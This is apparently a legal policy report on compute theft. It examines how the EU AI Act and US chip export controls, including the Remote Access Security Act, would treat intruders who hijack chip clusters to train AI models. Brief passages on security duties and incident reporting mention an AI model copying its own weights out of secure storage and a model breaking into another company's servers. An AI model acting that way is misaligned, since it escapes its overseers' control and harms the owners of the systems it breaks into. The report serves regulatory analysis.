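The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold for treating the modifier as a provider. An intruder who used stolen chips to remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model would probably need much less, and so would not become a provider. The same is true of a hobbyist who did it on rented chips.

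### Is the thief a provider?

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines a provider of a general-purpose model as a person or body that develops one, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. The definition covers natural persons, companies, public authorities and any "other body", and it does not require the developer to own or rent the chips, or to have acquired them lawfully. A pseudonym under which an anonymous seller advertises the model would probably count as his name or trademark, since customers would know the product by it, though he might argue otherwise.

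The duties may fall on someone other than the thief. The European Commission gives the example of one actor who develops a model on behalf of another, and says the second actor is the provider if it puts the model on the market. So if a hacker hijacks a cluster to train a model for a paying client, and the client markets it, this part of the Act could apply only to the client. When several people or organisations develop a model for a joint venture, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the venture, which in a criminal gang might be the leader.

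"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not for payment. Article 3 does not define a commercial activity, and the Commission refers readers to its "Blue Guide" to EU product rules for guidance on placing on the market. The wording of the definition of "making available" does not require the activity to be lawful. Such a requirement would be odd, because a seller could then avoid the Act by committing a further offence.

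Giving a model away is a harder case. A company that offers a free model to attract customers is acting commercially, but a hacker who posts his model's weights on a public site out of mischief could reasonably argue that he is not. The Commission includes uploading a model to a public repository in its list of examples but does not discuss the uploader's motive.

The duties depend on where a model is supplied, and the definitions do not mention where the chips are. The European Commission says in a set of questions and answers that the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Someone who trained a model in a hijacked data centre in Germany would owe nothing under these articles if they sold it only in Brazil, but would be a provider if they sold it in Germany, even if the data centre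 were in Brazil.

A person becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, but the duty to notify can arise before training ends, when there is no finished model. The European Commission deals with this in practice by addressing developers who train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". On this approach, a thief who plans to sell the model should notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating that the training run will exceed 10^25 operations, and he may still be using the victim's network at that point.

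### A criminal who keeps the model to himself

Suppose a criminal trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 operations on a hijacked cluster and keeps the weights to himself. He is not a provider, because he has not supplied the model to anyone. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act therefore has a coverage gap, in which a capable model exists and no one has to assess it. The theft does not cause this gap, since a company that trained the same model on its own chips and kept it private would also be exempt.

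The thief's position is less clear once he uses the model. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a developer's own model from the duties if the developer uses it only for internal processes, those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, and they do not affect people's rights. The exception does not extend to models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains. The Commission's later *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it internally in a way that affects the rights of natural persons in the Union.

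A criminal who uses his private model to write fraudulent messages to people in Spain, or to break into their bank accounts, surely affects their rights. Under the Commission's reading, he would therefore be a provider, even though no one else ever had access to the model. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which requires a "supply" in the course of a commercial activity, because he uses the model against his victims without supplying it to them. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot by themselves create duties missing from its articles, so he would have a serious defence.

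Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, has examined the same question for companies that deploy their most capable models internally. It is not persuaded that these models fall outside the Act because the provision on scope mentions only placing models on the market, and not "putting into service", the Act's term for first use of an AI system. Frontier developers generally build the model into a larger AI system before they use it, and when a developer puts a system containing its own model into service, recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. Apollo Research allows one exception.

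If Apollo Research is right, the criminal is in a similar position. If he combines his model with software that lets it browse the web and run programs, and uses the result in the EU for his own purposes, he may have put an AI system into service and thereby placed the model on the market. But the definition of putting into service requires use "in the Union", so he would have a better case that he had not done this if he worked outside the EU.

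Suppose instead that the criminal used 2 × 10^25 operations. The model would be presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class, and he could no longer rely on the exception for internal use. Losing that exception would matter only if he had otherwise placed the model on the market. If he merely stored the weights, he would probably remain outside the Act, even though they would be more dangerous if someone else obtained them.

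### A criminal who sells access

In the second, simpler case, the same criminal opens a website where customers in the EU can use the same model of 2 × 10^25 operations for a monthly fee. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include access through a web chatbot, a cloud service or an application programming interface (which lets other programs send requests to the model). He meets every part of the definition because he develops the model, offers it under the name of his site and takes payment.

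He should therefore have notified the Commission early and, if he lives outside the EU, appointed a representative there. He should have documented his training process, adopted a copyright policy and published a summary of his training data. Because of the model's size, he must also test it, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. He must secure the model's physical infrastructure too, even if the model is still running on the hijacked servers, which belong to someone else.

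He will presumably do none of this, in which case he has violated the Act several times over, apart from the offences he committed in taking the chips. He is not using a loophole, because he cannot claim to have kept to the wording of the rules. A registered company that sold the same model and ignored the same duties would be in breach in the same way, but theft changes how likely the authorities are to find out who is responsible.

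The guidelines also let a developer clearly and unequivocally exclude distribution and use of its model in the EU. If a foreign company nevertheless builds the model into a product for European customers, that company becomes the provider in the developer's place. A criminal could post such a notice on his website, as a lawful developer could, but it would protect him only if he observed it himself. The Commission designed the rule so that somebody is always responsible for a model that reaches Europe.

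### Duties on the potential victim

The Act's drafters considered thieves, but mainly as people who might attack a provider. Article 55, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The duty to guard against intruders falls on the provider, a company that can be inspected and fined.

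The dangers this duty addresses include accidental model leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft, according to Recital 115 in the European Commission's edition. The recital suggests that providers secure weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with digital and physical access controls. Like the defences that had to be reported under Biden's order, these would prevent compute theft only as a side effect. The recital relates the duty to systemic risks, which the Act defines as arising from a model's capabilities, and does not mention intruders who train their own model.

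The most detailed account of what adequate security involves is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which providers can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance. The chapter asks signatories to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their defences must withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the external threats as a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million for the operation and substantial attack infrastructure already in place, but no existing access to the target.

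Such a team could plausibly try to hijack a cluster, so a provider that met its Security Goal would be well defended against compute theft by ordinary criminals. Signatories must implement the measures in an appendix to the chapter or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. They describe these measures in a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The chapter's definition of insider threats also covers threats from AI models, including a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.

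The limits of the commitment show that it is meant to protect model weights rather than computing power. Its stated purpose is to keep the systemic risks that could come from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft at an acceptable level. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and the commitment ends when the provider publishes or securely deletes the weights. These limits make sense for weights, which lose most of their value to a thief once a better model is free to download, but they make less sense for chips, because the cluster that runs the model is worth as much to a thief as before.

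Samwald and colleagues also allow signatories to phase in security as the model's capabilities grow. At the beginning of a training run, the weights contain almost nothing worth stealing, but the provider may already be operating its largest cluster. A careful company would still protect such expensive hardware, though mainly for its own commercial reasons. Neither the exemption nor the phasing-in accounts for the hardware's value to other people.

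Many chips also fall outside the duty, which applies only to the infrastructure of models with systemic risk. The European Commission noted in 2024 that a handful of companies develop such models. A university computing centre or cloud company that hosts none of them has no duties under Article 55, however many chips it operates, though other cybersecurity laws may bind it.

### Whether hijacked chips are a serious incident

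Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition fits the theft of computing power poorly. If an intruder uses a company's chips for a month, the company loses money and computing time, which might count as harm to property, but the intruder causes that loss, not a malfunction of an AI system.

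The European Commission reads the duty more broadly for general-purpose models. In its guidelines, it considers that providers must report serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the removal of weights. If an intruder took over a large part of the cluster a provider was using to train a frontier model, the provider would probably have to report it, even if the intruder never opened the files containing the weights. The Commission does not define "serious" here, so a provider might not report the theft of a few hundred idle chips.

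The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) is narrower on this point. It sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from when the signatory learns that its own model was involved. The deadline applies when the model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to the breach. If a human intruder logs in with a stolen password and trains a separate model, the provider's model did not lead to the breach.

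| What happens | Reportable on the Commission's reading? | Covered by the Code's five-day deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses chips that hold a systemic-risk model, but does not touch that model | Probably, if the breach is serious | Doubtful |
| The intruder also copies the model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder uses chips that hold no systemic-risk model | No | No |
| A systemic-risk model itself breaks into another company's servers | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes, if the breach is serious |

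The first case therefore depends on an interpretation in non-binding guidelines, which goes further than the reporting provisions in the American laws. A cautious provider would report. In the third case, these rules would not require the victim to tell the AI Office anything, even if the intruder's model were among the most capable in the world. Recital 115 also fits the narrower view, since it refers to an incident that "the development or use of the model causes".

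### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had to comply, but the Commission could not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider solely for failing to notify it of a model above the threshold. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

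In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says its work during the first year consisted of receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice. It intends to try dialogues first and use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. Shortly before those powers took effect, the Commission also announced its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model report suspected breaches by the model's provider.

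This approach suits companies that respond to regulators, but the powers are hard to use against an anonymous offender. The authorities need to know where to send a request for information, and they can collect a fine only from an identifiable debtor with assets that a court can seize. A recall works only if the person who controls the model obeys, and it cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. Providers based abroad must appoint a representative in the EU so that the authorities have someone to deal with, but only a provider willing to be found will appoint one.

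Under Article 52, the European Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk without the offender's cooperation, if it becomes aware of a model that nobody has notified. It must also keep a public list of such models. A listing might warn off businesses that had bought access in good faith, and one of them might be the first to complain. It would not stop people who bought the model for criminal purposes. The Commission also cannot simply treat the website that hosts the weights as the provider. In the Commission's own example, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the provider.

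The Commission's powers would be more useful against a thief that operates publicly, such as an established AI company that trained part of its model on chips it had accessed with stolen credentials and then sold the model across Europe under its own brand. The Commission could demand the company's records, examine the model and fine the company for any duty it had neglected. If the company had notified, tested and documented everything correctly, however, the theft would not in itself put it in breach of Articles 51 to 55, and the victim would have to rely on the criminal law against hacking.

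## US export controls on AI chips

US export controls on AI chips apply at an earlier stage than compute thresholds and are meant to keep the hardware from certain foreign buyers, above all the Chinese military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most of the duties fall on companies that sell, ship and resell chips, while the targets are largely foreign organisations.

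### What BIS said it wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS gave the aim as restricting China's access to "advanced computing for its military modernization". BIS said China was using such computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons systems, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Under this policy, a chip sold to a civilian firm may be used for military work without the seller knowing.

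A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) referred to "preventing or limiting" the further development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It also said that China wanted to use AI models trained on these chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

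BIS also said it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade. For this it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. In the Act, Congress set a policy of restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, but it also declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. These aims can conflict, because a ban that deprived American chipmakers of foreign customers might weaken the industry Congress wanted to protect.

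### Item, destination, user and use

Whether an export is controlled depends first on the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The 2022 rule created ECCN 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The EAR measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), above the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800 in place since 2023.

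Whether the exporter needs a licence, and is likely to get one, then depends on three further facts:

- **Destination.** In 2022 the new requirement covered exports to China. In 2023 BIS extended it to several other groups of countries, leaving out close allies. Officials would presume denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and approval for most of the rest.
- **End user.** The presumption of approval disappears if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in a third country. It also keeps an Entity List of named organisations to which exports need a licence.
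- **End use.** Some items need a licence if the exporter knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China, for example, or a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

The basic licence requirement for sending a listed chip to a listed country applies whatever the exporter believes about the customer. Most end-use controls, by contrast, depend on "knowledge". Under the EAR, this includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately ignores the signs. A company therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions. In 2023 BIS added five "red flags", warning signs that should prompt an exporter to investigate.

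Existing US export controls generally bound Americans who helped foreign weapons programmes only if they knew what their work was for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found this standard too weak because military-civil fusion made the purpose of the work hard to know. In 2022 it therefore required a licence for certain support for advanced chip production in China, even where the person giving it could not determine the precise end use. This rule was easier to enforce, but it also restricted some harmless work.

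### General Prohibition Ten and letters to named firms

Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may sell, buy, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. A repair company that services chips it knows were smuggled commits its own violation. The prohibition is also one of the few EAR rules that control services. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the regulations otherwise cover commodities, software and technology, plus certain work by Americans on missiles and on biological and chemical weapons.

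The government can also notify a company by letter that particular exports need a licence. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It is useful where a control depends on what the company knows, because after receiving the letter the company can no longer say that it was unaware of the risk.

In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce sent such a letter to Anthropic about its AI models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that the letter required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Its legal basis was a set of controls on military-intelligence users and uses. The letter did not create an entry on the Commerce Control List, and so did not specify which part of a model it controlled.

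The letter applied to anyone who sent or took a model out of the country "in any manner". Copying the weights to a server in Paris seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether the letter covers a customer in Paris who types questions to a model running in Virginia, since the weights do not move. IAPS infers that Anthropic read the letter as covering remote use, because the company shut off access to the models themselves. IAPS is unsure whether current law supports that reading.

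### Stealing chips and shipping them

If thieves take a pallet of H100s from a warehouse in Texas and fly it to Shenzhen without the required licence, they violate the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), just as a smuggler who bought the chips would. Under the EAR, an export includes sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, regardless of who owns it. The warehouse owner does not violate the EAR unless it helped the thieves. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it a basic concept that the person who exports an item does not cause a third person's later reexport.

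If the thieves sell the chips in Ohio instead, they have not exported them, because shipments between American states are not exports. If they steal chips from a foreign data centre and sell them to somebody in the same country, they may have made a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Such a transfer needs a licence if the controls apply to that country or to the new user. A buyer who knows that the chips left the United States unlawfully is subject to General Prohibition Ten.

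Physical theft is therefore not a loophole in the chip controls. Stolen chips that reach China are an enforcement problem, the same one customs officers have to solve for purchased chips.

### Hacking out controlled technology

The EAR also control information, through companion entries to ECCN 3A090 that cover related software and the "technology" used to design or produce the chips. A hacker in Shenzhen who copies a chip designer's confidential files obtains information that the designer would have needed a licence to send him.

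Before 2016 the regulations did not spell out who was responsible for such a transfer. They said that "release" happened through visual inspection, oral exchange or the application of personal knowledge. According to Export Law Blog, BIS charged the company Intevac with releasing hard-disk technology because it had given a Russian employee a login and password for its server. Intevac had provided the password itself, so the case did not settle what would happen if someone stole one.

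The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed hackers directly in June 2016. Under section 734.15(b), any act that causes a release of technology or software, to oneself or to another person, requires the same authorisation as an export to that person. BIS explained that "the hacker is the one responsible" for the theft of technology, not the unwitting victim. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15* (2016) still worded the provision the same way in February 2026.

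Section 734.15(b) has no knowledge element, so the hacker in Shenzhen is liable even if he copied a whole server without realising that it held controlled files. The victim is liable only if it was complicit, for instance by conspiring with the hacker or by putting the files in a database knowing that he would take them.

A companion provision, section 734.19, requires people to get authorisation before passing on passwords, decryption keys or other "access information" if they know that the transfer would result in an unauthorised release. An engineer who sells his login to a foreign competitor could violate this section, but one who is tricked into revealing his by a fraudulent email would not, because he does not know that a release will result. BIS first proposed listing the unauthorised release of keys as a separate violation. Commenters objected that this might turn every key into a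 controlled item, so BIS tied the duty to the information that the key unlocks.

BIS has since added a paragraph to *§ 734.19* of the Code of Federal Regulations on software licence keys, which allow a customer to use a program or a piece of hardware. This paragraph might cover a thief who sent such a key abroad. A stolen cloud login is harder to fit into it, since a login identifies a user rather than activating a product.

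The anti-hacking provisions are also limited, because they require an authorisation only where an export to the same recipient would need one. An American in Ohio who steals chip designs and keeps them there therefore breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but not section 734.15(b). During the 2016 rulemaking, a commenter pointed out that the exemption for published information did not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws dealt with such cases.

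Model weights raise a further difficulty, because section 734.15(b) helps only if some control covers them. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule created an entry for certain closed weights, but the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. The letter to Anthropic placed a duty on Anthropic, and a hacker who stole Mythos 5 and copied it abroad would not have received it. Prosecutors could argue that he needed a licence to the same extent as the company, or that he knew he was supplying a military-intelligence agency, but either argument would be less simple than pointing to an entry on the Control List.

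### Using a chip from a distance

An intruder who trains a model on somebody else's chips leaves both the chips and the owner's files where they are. BIS has never published an opinion on this situation. Its position on lawful cloud customers comes from three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises:

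- In 2009, BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter when a customer uses that capacity to create data and then exports the data.
- In 2011, it concluded that because the provider is not the exporter, it does not need licences for foreign IT staff who have access to customers' controlled data on its network.
- In 2014, it concluded that letting customers use a program in the cloud is not an export of the program if they do not download it.

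The opinions are based on the difference between moving an item and using it. A Chinese company that rents an H100 in Singapore sends instructions to the chip and receives results, but the rental doesn't move the chip across a border. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026) still describes this as the general position but warns that remote access to controlled technology can be an export.

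If a paying customer in China receives no export of the chip, an intruder in China presumably doesn't either. But this is an inference. Latham & Watkins stresses that the opinions depend on their particular facts and concern the responsibilities of cloud companies, not their users. BIS also did not have to consider an owner who had not agreed to the use.

A prosecutor might try two other arguments. The first is that the intrusion counts as a transfer within a country, since the intruder arguably becomes a new end user of a chip in a foreign data centre. But a cloud company would then make a transfer every time it rented a chip to a different customer, which is difficult to reconcile with BIS's approach to cloud computing. The second relies on General Prohibition Ten, which someone who knowingly hijacks a cluster of smuggled chips may violate because he is using items he knows were exported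 unlawfully. If the owner imported the chips lawfully, there is no earlier violation for the intruder to know about, and breaking into the computer does not create one under the EAR.

The intruder might still export what he makes, since the 2009 opinion implies that the user is the exporter of his own results. If he ran chip-design software on the stolen cluster and sent himself technology that the Control List covers, he could need a licence. He would usually not need one for an ordinary language model's weights while the controls on weights are unenforced.

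In 2022, BIS wanted to restrict China's "access to advanced computing", which a Chinese weapons laboratory would gain by hijacking an American cluster. But the licence requirements apply to the movement of chips, software and technology, so the chip rules BIS wrote in 2022 and 2023 do not cover this kind of compute theft. It is still a crime under hacking law.

BIS knew about remote use of chips by then. In its 2023 notice, it asked the public how to address foreign companies that develop AI models on rented infrastructure, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, answered that question in its comment. The question concerned customers of cloud companies. An interim rule of November 2026 and the pending Remote Access Security Act both address remote use more directly.

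### What China could buy in 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip that calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), a January rule required the Chinese purchaser to have procedures for export compliance, including screening its own customers, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product. The administration argued that the chips on sale were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

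Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish them. Chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers between December and May, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have military ties.

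The approvals are hard to reconcile with the purpose BIS gave in 2022. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out "any serious national security review", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia said the licences had strict conditions and limited volumes.

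However, Mathur (2026) notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the published records mark the approved orders "not shipped". None of the approved chips had left by May, according to Lau and colleagues, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The approval figures therefore show how far the government was willing to relax its controls, not how much compute China gained.

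### Megaspeed

Other chips may have reached China without approval. Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer, came under investigation in 2024. The Commerce Department had noticed suspicious activity while looking for diverted semiconductors, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the two departments' joint statement).

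BIS did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision and after weeks of press coverage and criticism from both parties. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld had reported a complaint by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, that BIS had added no Chinese company to the list since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) confirms that BIS had made no listings of any kind since that October.

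Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed any item covered by the EAR, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not have to prove in court that they had already done so, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports a dispute over the listing's effect. McGuire points out that the listing lacks the footnote BIS usually adds to cover foreign-made goods containing American technology. This could matter because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. A BIS spokesperson rejected his reading and said that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made.

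The listing does not recover the chips Megaspeed already has. If investigators establish that some of them went to China unlawfully, General Prohibition Ten would prohibit anyone who knows this from repairing or reselling them. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips it bought, and the EAR already prohibit such diversion. BIS had the powers it needed but took more than two years to use the Entity List.

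### Prevention or delay

Whether such leaks mean the controls have failed depends on what a denial rule is meant to achieve. On a strict view, it fails whenever the target obtains the capability, by any route. The US-China Business Council told BIS that its controls were not significantly depriving China of advanced technology from third countries, and were pushing American products out of the Chinese market. Other critics think the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, although the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China was already pursuing self-reliance.

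On the other view, a denial rule succeeds to the extent that the target gets less computing power, gets it later or pays more for it than it otherwise would have. A smuggler has to bribe people, set up shell companies and accept that some shipments will be seized, and a buyer who depends on smugglers cannot plan a large data centre with much confidence.

Statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly support this second view. It wrote of "preventing or limiting" dangerous developments and left room for licences. When companies complained in 2023 that the first rule had taken effect too quickly, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised against controls on American cloud companies that rent to Chinese customers, partly because of the size of the problem, which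 assumes that some access is tolerable. Even Mast, a harsh critic of the chip sales, was worried about the volume of trade, arguing that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia's chips were "sold freely".

The second view is hard to disprove because officials can always say that China would have had more without the controls. Testing it fairly requires an estimate of what China would have bought, and the licensing records provide a rough one. BIS had not approved about 2.5 million of the chips requested in those six months. The real reduction was probably smaller, since some applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get and some buyers may have found computing power elsewhere.

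The second view seems right for a contest between two national AI industries, because the outcome depends on total computing power over several years. An intruder who controlled 10,000 H100s for a month would get about as much computation as the 880,000 approved chips could perform in eight hours. The strict view is more convincing for dangers that need little compute, such as the biological models for which Biden's order set a much lower threshold. If a weapons programme needed only one such model, keeping millions of chips out of China would not make up for the theft of enough computing power to train it.

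## Rules on renting controlled chips through the cloud

Renting chips in another country gave Chinese companies a simpler way around the American chip controls than smuggling. The controls restricted the supply of advanced chips to China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that these companies could still use the chips remotely by renting capacity in third countries, some of them in Southeast Asia. BIS had advised years earlier that a company selling computing capacity is not exporting anything, so neither the data centre nor its tenant seemed to need a licence. Members of Congress came to call this a loophole.

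Import figures give a rough, indirect measure of this trade. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips in these years, far above what the size of their economies would suggest, and companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. The figures also include chips for local businesses and chips that smugglers later moved on. The essay assumes that some smuggling took place, but suggests there was little reason to smuggle chips when companies could deliver the computing power to China in apparent compliance with the law.

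If BIS's old advice was correct, renting of this kind fits the definition of a loophole. The chips never go to China or to a Chinese buyer, so the parties comply with the wording of the controls, but the tenant still gets the advanced computing that BIS set out to withhold in 2022. Both sides can sign a contract and show it to their lawyers, whereas an intruder has no comparable defence. Intrusion is a coverage gap in the chip controls, and the intruder would have done the same thing if BIS had worded them differently.

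A company that can rent an H100 for a few dollars an hour has little reason to risk a criminal investigation by stealing the use of one. If the government stops companies from renting the chips, theft becomes more attractive to the few that would consider it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) amends the Export Control Reform Act to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to an item as well as its export. In December 2025, Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and three other senators from both parties had introduced a different version, S. 3519. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), defines remote access much more narrowly.

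| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under the export control statute | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| User | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and other persons of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Means of access | Any network connection | A cloud infrastructure service |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
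| Finding by the Secretary of Commerce | The use could pose a serious risk | The use has demonstrated a serious risk |
| State of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | Not part of the definition |
| What BIS could regulate | Remote access, including its provision | The provision of remote access |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

Each version would authorize BIS to write regulations but would prohibit nothing by itself, so the legal position of tenants and thieves would not change until BIS used that authority. The House text would also require the Secretary to tell two congressional committees which risk a planned regulation addresses, how it does so and what it might cost the economy, but the Secretary would not need their approval.

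A hacker in Minsk who takes over H100s in a German data centre would meet almost every element of the House definition. He is a foreign person, he uses the internet, he is not where the chips are, and he acts on purpose. The word "access" does not imply the owner's consent. The remaining element is a finding by the Secretary that the use of the item could pose a serious risk, and the text does not specify whether each user requires a new finding. If each user does, the definition would be of little use against an intruder nobody has noticed. If one finding can cover a whole class of uses, such as training large models, BIS could require every foreign person to hold a licence for those uses, and the hacker would violate the regulation by not having one.

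The definition oddly includes "negligent" access, though people rarely use a remote supercomputer by accident. The word might cover a foreign company that rents from a reseller without asking what kind of chips it is getting. It describes the foreign person's access, not the precautions of a data centre that carelessly lets an intruder in. The bill also preserves the existing standard for proving a defendant's state of mind in criminal cases. BIS would therefore have a weak case if it used this clause to penalise poor security.

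The Senate text would not cover the hacker in Minsk, because Belarus is not a listed country. North Korea is listed, but the text would cover a North Korean state hacker only if he gained access "through a cloud infrastructure service". The bill uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of that term, under which a provider lets a consumer run software on processing power and storage that the provider supplies. If the hacker takes over a customer's account at a cloud company, he is arguably using such a service, though not as its customer. If he breaks into a university's own cluster, he is not using a cloud service.

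The main power in the Senate text is also a power over suppliers. It would allow BIS to regulate "the provision of remote access", and a hacked company has not provided access in the ordinary sense. Some amendments to the penalty and enforcement sections refer to people who "remotely access" items. A prosecutor could cite these, but it would be strange to read them as creating an offence that the main grant of authority leaves out.

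The floor debate in the House was about rental, and none of the speakers mentioned break-ins. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, complained that physical export controls do not apply to remote access, so the Chinese Communist Party could use American technology through the cloud. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, criticised President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

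One speech suggests that some members had a narrower bill in mind than the one before them. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered foreign persons "of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the House text applies to any foreign person. His description and his examples of surveillance, dangerous AI models and offensive cyber tools closely match the Senate text.

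The sponsors talked only about customers, which is good evidence of what prompted the bill but weaker evidence of how far its wording extends. The House was using a fast procedure that is meant for bills with broad support and needs a two-thirds majority, so members had little reason to discuss unusual cases. A court would start with the enacted text. If the House text became law and BIS wrote an equally broad regulation, a foreign intruder could hardly escape it by citing the sponsors' remarks.

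The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, a separate chip export bill, contains its own ban on remote access, while the Remote Access Security Act leaves that decision to BIS.

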